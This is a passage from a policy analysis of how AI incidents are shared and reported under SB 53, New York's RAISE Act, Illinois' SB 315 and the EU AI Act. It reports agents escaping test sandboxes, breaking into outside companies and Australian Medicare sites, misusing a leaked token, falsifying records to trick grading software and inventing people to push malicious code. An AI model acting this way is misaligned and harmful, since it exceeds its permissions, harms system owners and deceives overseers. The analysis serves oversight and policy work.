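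Faster sharing wouldn't have prevented most of the damage. A warning in April might have stopped Gemini in May, but somebody would have had to read the logs first, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. A private warning could have helped between July 23, when Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests, and July 29, when OpenAI heard from Irregular. None of the companies has said whether the others were still testing on Irregular's systems during those six days.

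The Forum's agreement might not have covered the fault anyway. It covers weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities of models. An open connection in a contractor's network is none of these, although a member could argue that the break-ins revealed a dangerous capability.

Irregular was in the best position to warn everyone because it could see every client's tests, but it also owed each client confidentiality. In early August it declined to say whether other clients had the same problem, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Its later account of the incidents still gave no total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes a computer scientist, Alan Woodward, who found nothing in the account that an outsider could test.

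Confidentiality was a poor reason for Irregular not to warn its other clients, if it had any. It could have told each one that "the environment you used between these dates was connected to the internet" without naming anybody else. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that buyers should ask whether a tester could tell them, months later, if a faulty configuration had affected their tests. A clause requiring this would be easy to add to a contract, though the tester would have to record which configuration each test used. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular now plans to share information faster. Semafor reports that it has also completely disconnected the models it tests from the internet.

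Google told the three companies and federal authorities about the breaches but initially chose not to announce them publicly because no damage had occurred, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers find weaknesses and report them, but companies running a bug bounty invite people to look for weaknesses, and these three had not. Google confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported them on September 19, about seven weeks after Irregular had told Google.

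Another incident that summer involved two developers' models more directly. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models with internet access deliberately switched on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another laboratory's agent had left publicly visible. The Institute detected unusual activity on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. As with Irregular, an outside tester was the one that could see both companies' models.

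### Cybersecurity's sharing centres and the 2015 Act

Competing companies already share cybersecurity information through dedicated organisations. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, and banks opened one the following year. Health care, energy and other industries have their own. Newer information sharing and analysis organisations, or ISAOs, do similar work but are not tied to one industry.

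Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are sending its staff a false invoice containing malicious software. The bank sends its information-sharing centre a copy of the software and the internet addresses the criminals used. The centre can remove the bank's name, check the details and pass them to other members, which then block the addresses. A label on the warning shows how widely recipients may share it. Red restricts it to the people who received it, amber to their organisation and those of its clients who need to know, and green to the wider community, while clear allows sharing with anyone.

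A bank risks less by sharing anonymously, because the other banks learn about the invoice but not who opened it. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, because there are so few leading developers that a rival might recognise the model from a transcript alone.

American companies were still nervous about legal consequences, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It doesn't require anyone to share. It protects companies that exchange cyber threat indicators, meaning the technical details of an attack or weakness, and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose:

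- Nobody can sue a company for sharing in the way the Act sets out.
- The exchange doesn't break antitrust law, though price-fixing and similar conduct remain illegal.
- Giving the information to the federal government doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- The public can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests.
- Regulators can't use what a company has shared to take enforcement action over its lawful activities.

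In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

The Act was written to last ten years and expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and, after another short lapse, extended it in February 2026 until September 30, 2026. Companies can rely on the Act for information they share after that date only if Congress has renewed it. Information they shared while it was in force keeps its protection.

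Even when in force, the Act covers only some AI failures. It protects information about attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. That probably includes a prompt that makes an agent hand over customers' records, but probably not the lecturer's table, because the assistant keeps working normally and no data leaks. A developer sharing the table with a rival would have to rely on the general reasoning of 2014, which makes a lawsuit unlikely to succeed but doesn't rule one out.

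### Proposals for an AI equivalent

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended an information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would circulate warnings about AI security threats among the industries that run critical infrastructure. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, including the ISACs and the Forum's own agreement, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. That is probably true for the Forum's members, but it doesn't help developers who are shut out of every existing channel.

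An alliance of makers and users of open systems, convened by the chipmaker Nvidia, made a broader proposal. On August 4, 2026, more than 120 organisations in the alliance announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would promptly notify any organisation affected. Analysts would examine the whole system around a failure, including its tools, suppliers and human operators. The exchange would then publish lessons, tests and detection rules for others to reuse, and no single company could control its findings.

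SAFE would have suited the Irregular breaches much better than the Forum's agreement, because it expressly covers suppliers and the environments in which models run. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be SAFE's most valuable material, because nobody otherwise publishes cases in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to get through. But SAFE is only a draft, and it might have trouble keeping a dangerous finding secret among so many organisations. Companies might send it their minor failures and share the serious ones only with a smaller group.

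### Closed channels and reporting duties

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing must not trigger reporting duties, which could mean either of two rules. Under the narrow one, telling a rival about a fault would never in itself create a duty to report. This seems sensible, because if the pharmacy assistant's developer had to file a report whenever it warned a rival, its lawyers would tell it to stop giving warnings.

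A broader rule would excuse a company from reporting an event because it had already discussed it in a confidential forum. That would be a serious mistake, because a company could escape a legal duty by telling its competitors. The duty should depend on what happened and when the company knew, regardless of whom else it has told. The Frontier Model Forum says it isn't involved in mandatory reporting, and it hasn't asked for the broader exemption. But a legislature could create that exemption by accident if it wrote the Forum's warning into law carelessly.

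One compromise, modeled on the 2015 Act, would bar regulators from using a shared message to punish the sender but let them investigate the event with other evidence, including the company's own logs. Companies would then lose little by sharing.

Developers have good reasons to keep a channel small. Members are more candid with people they know, and each new member makes a jailbreak more likely to leak. Some developers might release a model openly and be unable to fix it afterwards. Others may have weak security or close ties to a hostile government.

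Developers outside the group still have a strong complaint. A small developer may use the same contractor, or build on similar training data, and learn of a fault months after the six members do. Its users are just as exposed. Larger companies could also use their better information to influence the rules. According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argues that calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories set standards for everyone else and keep their lead. His company competes with them, so he has an interest too. But his worry is harder to dismiss because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

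The events of 2026 are a reason for more openness than the Forum's agreement provides. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack also prompted the Anthropic review that found the Irregular breaches. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

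The American government has since asked for wider disclosure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute and two security agencies, tells companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share near misses as well as incidents with the government, and give the public details as early as feasible where appropriate. None of the ten practices is specifically about warning rivals, though a developer that used the same faulty test environment ought to count as an affected party.

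The Forum could address much of the complaint without opening its private channel to everyone. In February it said it would begin sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It could admit any developer that meets a published security standard and let an outside body hear appeals from those it rejects. For each serious fault, members could agree on a date by which the Forum would send non-member developers a report that omits the dangerous details. For example, a small company that had hired Irregular needed only the dates of the open connection, which members could have shared without revealing any secrets.

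## Reports that laws require developers to give regulators

No law requires developers to join a sharing forum or to send anything to one they have joined. But the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to give regulators a small set of records. By late 2026 the European and Californian laws were in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

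The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is a milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy many of SB 53's definitions word for word. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general model with more than 10^26 calculations. The heavier duties fall only on large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million.

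The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out the requirements in more detail, and developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

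| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; published safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Model duties since August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Risk records to send | Large developers: summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | The same as New York, plus a redacted copy of the yearly audit report | A model report by the time the model goes on the market (code); technical documentation on request (Act) |
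| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Without undue delay (Act); 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) |
| Records to keep | Originals of redacted public documents, for five years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report until five years after the model's withdrawal | Documentation for at least 10 years (code) |
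| First reader | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that barely counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers.

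### What SB 53 requires developers to send

Under SB 53, a developer sends the state two kinds of confidential record: summaries of its risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use means the company's own work with its models, such as running agents that write its software. Outsiders can't observe this work, and it often involves unreleased models.

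A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

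The developer decides how to assess these risks and writes the summary. It doesn't have to attach test results or transcripts, and the office has no express power under SB 53 to demand them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but proving that a summary was misleading would require records that only the developer holds.

A developer must also report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

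1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

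The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use. This is little more than the bare finding, so an engineer at another company couldn't use it to fix anything.

If the pharmacy assistant ran on a model large enough for SB 53 to apply, and a customer died after taking a dose it recommended, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the death. One death is far below the threshold of 50, and the developer wouldn't have lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. The pathogen near miss wouldn't qualify either, because it harmed nobody. It might appear in the summary that a large developer must publish with each new model, which covers its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

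Developers may redact these published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what sort of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

### Why the public can't request the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblowing reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. Because the state constitution protects that right, the legislature had to justify the exemption. It said the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

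That is a good reason to keep an unrepaired weakness secret, but not an old incident that the developer has fixed. The exemption covers the entire report and has no end date, so a journalist couldn't get even the date of an incident from the office this way. The family of an injured customer would have to seek the records from the developer in court.

From January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could identify the company, but one vague enough to prevent this may not be much use to anyone trying to avoid the same accident.

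### The Hugging Face attack and the incident definition

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of the definition in California's SB 53, because it was serious, the agents acted on their own, and much of what they did is on record. Goyal and colleagues say the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting because the definition covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

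The incident fits most of the definition. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI had arguably lost control of them. But nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion, so the incident appears to fall short of every harm threshold.

The provision on deceptive models is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require an injury or a financial loss. The investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices found that agents had planted false entries in some of their own records and cooperated to trick the grading software. These techniques were deceptive, but OpenAI could answer that grading software isn't a safety control and that the false entries the investigators found were small experiments.

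OpenAI could also point out that the incident began in an evaluation. But SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than Goyal and colleagues' summary suggests. ExploitGym was designed to make agents attack a target program, not to test whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. The developer would then be the first to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

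Goyal and colleagues are therefore probably right about how a company would read the definition, but a lawyer could reasonably argue for a duty to report. If OpenAI had filed a report anyway, outsiders couldn't get it through a public-records request.

New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. An earlier version of New York's law was wider. According to the National Law Review, its list of safety incidents included the critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. The attack would have fitted that wording much better, because OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another and from the internet, and failed. The final version, signed in March 2026, replaced that wording with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm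 Wiley, describes this as bringing New York's law closer to California's, apart from differences such as the 72-hour deadline.

### Model reports and requests in the European Union

A developer covered by the AI Act's systemic-risk rules must test its model, including with adversarial tests, and document the testing. The developer must also keep technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of the developer's internal and external red-teaming.

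Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security also prepare a model report for each such model that explains what risks they found, how they tested for them and why they consider the model acceptable to release. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

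Those samples are the biggest difference from California. With five randomly chosen transcripts, an official can see whether the pharmacy assistant refused a dangerous question or misunderstood it. Five are too few to check a score from an 800-question test, but random selection makes it harder for the developer to show only its best examples.

The code also requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). A signatory is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. It must include any available reports by these evaluators in its own report, as far as confidentiality agreements permit. A restrictive contract with an evaluator could therefore limit what the AI Office receives.

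If the material is inadequate, the Commission can request documents and information. It must state the purpose of each request, specify what it needs and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for withholding the material or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and it can arrange an evaluation of the model. The Commission made its first binding requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect. The power to request information matters more than the exact contents of the model report, because officials can use it to follow up on any gaps they find.

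Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The public can still ask for documents under the Union's general access rules, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. California's exemption doesn't require officials to weigh the public interest in this way.

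European incident reporting is also wider than SB 53's. The Act covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, so the overdose could qualify. The code gives signatories ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, and it lists cyberattacks among its examples of such breaches. The Hugging Face attack fits that description far better than it fits SB 53's. A developer might still argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model it has never put on the European market.

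### Audit records in Illinois and California

Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring a yearly outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, published reports and internal-use summaries. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law takes effect a year before the audit requirement and certain other duties.

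The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the originals of documents the developer redacted before publication. But the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Developers have negotiated much the same conditions with embedded testers.

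The audit report states whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. It also lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their method, and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. SB 315 also entitles the emergency agency and the attorney general to the report "with redactions". It doesn't expressly entitle them to the unredacted original, which the developer must keep.

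Suppose an Illinois auditor finds that the pharmacy assistant's developer broke a promise in its safety framework to monitor its internal agents completely. The developer deletes two pages from the report, citing cybersecurity. Officials receive only that explanation and the remaining pages, so they can't tell whether the deletion was necessary. They might obtain the original by suing, but they would have to suspect something first. It would be better to let an official read the original at the company's office, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

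Under SB 315, Illinois' Freedom of Information Act won't apply to unredacted audit reports, or to auditors' working papers and notes, held by state officials. But the law doesn't require auditors to keep working papers, and the developer can restrict copying and retention. An auditor who later has to defend a finding may have only the signed report to rely on.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors but do not require audits. According to CIO Dive, the bills set up a framework for outside verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

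The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating these organisations. When the state decides how to suspend or remove one, it must consider failures to maintain adequate documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. An organisation that let an Illinois developer take away all its notes might therefore have to explain to California why it has no records. California could avoid this problem by accepting working papers that stay in a locked room at the developer's office, provided the developer can't alter or destroy them.

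SB 813 also requires each designated organisation to report yearly on its standards, its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence. The organisation may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. These provisions do not require it to give the state its clients' test results.

Developers don't have to use these organisations, so they will need a reason to volunteer. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have given them one by having courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury happened. The final law makes an audit relevant evidence in such a case, but not conclusive. This is fairer to the injured person, but it gives the developer less in return for creating an audit record.

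The second law, AB 1405, deals more directly with confidentiality. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly describes a register of auditors who must meet minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises a draft that barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, and from preventing employees from whistleblowing or punishing them for it. The exceptions to confidentiality matter because, without one for serious dangers, an auditor could not warn the state about the kind of fault that audits are supposed to find.

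### What federal bills would add

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). No American state has imposed this requirement. OpenAI supports the bill. Goyal and colleagues also mention federal proposals for mandatory audits.

Developers can refuse an assessment, which weakens testers in most negotiations today. Compulsory embedding would remove that power, but it wouldn't by itself determine who receives the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She would add channels for reporting failed safety checks to relevant outsiders and a requirement to fix deficiencies.

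A federal law could also replace some of the state reports. All three states' laws would let a developer comply with their incident rules by following an approved federal regime that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would also require that regime to include comparable independent audits. New York, unlike California and Illinois, would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each incident report when it informed the federal government.

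### The Australian Medicare case

Reporting laws are also meant to inform whoever has to deal with the damage, and in 2026 they may have served a foreign government, Australia's, worst. Autonomous OpenAI agents breached Australian government websites in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agents gained access in June. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified the Australian government on September 10, and later admitted that its response had been inadequate. Goyal and colleagues list the incident among the events behind recent calls for better oversight.

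The notice came at least ten weeks after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI's discovery. Until then, the people responsible for the systems couldn't check what the agents had done or look for other intruders using the same way in. If the agents had exposed anyone's records, the government couldn't have warned those people.

The three American state laws would have done little about this, even if all of them had been in force. There was no known injury or damage close to $1 billion, so a developer could probably have concluded that there was no critical safety incident. If it had decided otherwise, it would have reported to state officials in California, New York or Illinois. The 24-hour rule requires notice to an appropriate authority, possibly a foreign one, but only for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. None of the three laws requires a developer whose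 model has broken into a system to tell the system's owner.

A shorter deadline would have addressed only part of the delay. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's and Illinois' start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the incident in June, none of these periods would have started then. Developers' safety frameworks must describe how they identify incidents, but the laws set no minimum standard for reading the logs.

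A separate duty to notify victims would be simple to write. A developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner within 72 hours, whether or not the event also met the definition of a critical safety incident. The notice would give the dates, the systems involved and whatever the developer knows about the data. The owner may need far more than a short and plain statement, so the developer would also have to answer questions and preserve the relevant logs.

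### Passing a report from one agency to another

In most cases, one regulator may give another a report, but the laws differ on which reports and to whom.

California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. Neither rule covers internal-use summaries or lists other states or foreign governments as recipients, so an official who wanted to send Australia a report about Medicare would need other legal authority.

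New York's office has more freedom and may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. Those entities would naturally include California's government and might include Australia's.

A transferred report keeps its exemption from New York's freedom of information law, but New York can't control the law that applies to the recipient. A federal agency, for example, would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for confidential business information. Before sending anything sensitive, the office would be wise to get a written agreement covering storage, further sharing and requests from the public.

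The European rules deal with this problem more directly. Article 78 doesn't prevent the Commission and national authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the Union where necessary, if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

None of the American laws sets up a way for the regulator to pass what it learns to other developers. If a report showed that the lecturer's table trick worked on every major model, California's office could tell the governor, but SB 53 doesn't make it responsible for warning the companies. The office could reasonably ask the developer that filed the report to warn them, or to agree to the office sharing a version without the developer's name.

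### Whether developers should have to report more

The best argument for wider duties is that SB 53 exists to produce evidence, and it probably missed the most informative accident of its first year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the law into practice from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem it was meant to solve. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports from developers let them learn before deciding. The guide says California will need to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another California's Office of Emergency Services.)

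A sensible addition would be to require a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission, whatever the damage. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare case and the break-ins during Irregular's tests, but not the thousands of times models misbehave inside properly sealed tests. It would also be easier to apply than the "materially increased catastrophic risk" standard, because a company can usually establish whether its model got into someone else's system.

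Developers reasonably object that a wider reporting duty with a short deadline would produce premature reports. Investigators needed weeks to understand the Hugging Face attack. A report written after 72 hours could easily name the wrong model or miss many of the victims, and a regulator might act on those errors.

The 72-hour notice could give only the date, the systems affected and what the developer has done to contain the problem, with each uncertain point marked. A fuller account could follow after 30 days. The three state laws now let a developer amend its report when it learns more. Requiring it to do so would prevent a mistaken first account from standing for years. An honest early mistake shouldn't count as a false statement.

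The Frontier Model Forum has warned that regulators could also receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. A duty to report every successful jailbreak might well have that effect, but a duty to report only break-ins wouldn't at present, since about a dozen cases from 2026 are publicly known. That number could grow quickly as agents do more work, so regulators would still need a way to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* counts this sorting among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

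The danger of leaks is harder to measure. Like a flaw-reporting hub, an agency that collects descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses becomes a target. California, New York and Illinois all tell officials to restrict access to reports about internal use, but not to reports of incidents that occur after a model's release. They should extend the protection to every report. California's office has been receiving reports for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it can keep them secure.

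A leak would do less harm if the agency didn't hold the most dangerous material. Officials rarely need a working exploit or a pathogen protocol in their own files to decide whether an incident is serious. The developer could send a clear description, preserve the complete logs, and let qualified officials inspect them on its premises. The state could then check the description without holding a file it may not be able to protect, but this would require a right of inspection that SB 53 doesn't expressly provide.

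## Voluntary testing agreements with governments

Government testers examine some unreleased models with the developers' permission, but have no legal right to access them. The two best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. Neither can order a company to hand over records, so what they learn depends on agreements that the company can abandon.

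### How an agreement works

Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer signs one of these agreements. It gives the institute access to a new model some weeks before release, perhaps with some filters switched off so that testers can see how the model behaves without them. The institute runs tests it has designed, for example to check whether the nursing-instructor trick still gets the model to give instructions for culturing a pathogen. It sends its findings to the developer, whose engineers fix what they can before release. Afterwards the institute may publish a full report, a short summary or nothing.

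Under a voluntary testing agreement, the government institute creates most of its records itself and collects few from the developer. It can learn a lot about the model but little about when the developer first knew of a fault, which an injured customer's family would most want to know.

When the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it said it would get access to their major new models before and after release and planned to suggest safety improvements. The announcement omitted many terms that a private tester's contract would specify, such as how much notice the institute would get, whether the company could ask for changes to a report, how long the government could keep the results, and which other officials could read them.

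Governments can withdraw even the announcement of an agreement. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its announcement while they completed an executive order. The testing may still have gone ahead, but the public could not confirm this from the website.

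### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

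Some officials wanted it to do less testing. That July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that he wanted it to set measurement standards that companies could use in their own evaluations.

The centre lost much of its control over its test results in 2026. In April, the White House removed its director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented that month's executive order on advanced models. The centre continued to evaluate models and work with other agencies, according to Hindustan Times.

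By October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

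In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The story, La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, adds that CAISSI had no permanent leader and that its annual budget was $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

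### Why it matters who reads the results

A developer that shows a model's weaknesses to government engineers expects help fixing them. If the same findings go to the White House, they could also affect whether the developer is allowed to release the model. Earlier in 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, although the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

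That history gives a developer reason to be less open, especially one that is already quarrelling with the administration. A developer may also worry about trade secrets, because White House advisers on AI have included technology investors, who might know people at rival companies. The reports contain no accusation that anyone passed on a test result, but a developer can't judge the risk without knowing who can read its results.

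Foreign partners have a further concern because Lutnick, when he renamed the centre in 2025, also directed it to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). If British testers found a serious fault in an American model, they would be sharing it with an office whose job includes opposing the stricter British rules that the finding might support.

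There is a good argument for bringing the centre closer to the president. Nobody in the federal government has to follow its advice, and a president should see the test results before deciding whether to restrict a model. Supporters told the Associated Press that the change could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

The informality is harder to defend. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry, and this would be hard to detect under an unwritten arrangement. The centre's scientists could reduce the risk by signing and dating their findings before anyone at the White House reads them, and sending the developer the same version, so that any later change could be traced.

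### Two British publications

Two AISI publications from 2026 describe agents that went beyond the limits of a cyber test. *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, covers agents that took unauthorised action on the real internet. The second, released on September 28, covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports the main results in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

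| | August report | September results |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Simulated networks, with real internet access switched on | A simulation that touched no live systems |
| Models | Seven, in 122 runs | GPT-6 Astra before its public release, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Numbers | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol | A completed supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of Astra's runs, 6.3 percent of Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's |
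| Safeguards | Developers' cyber filters off | Cyber filters off |
| Main limitation | A small number of events under very specific conditions | The model may have noticed that it was in a simulation |

The August report's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models didn't misbehave in any of their 44 runs. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave.

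In the most serious case, an agent invented people to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

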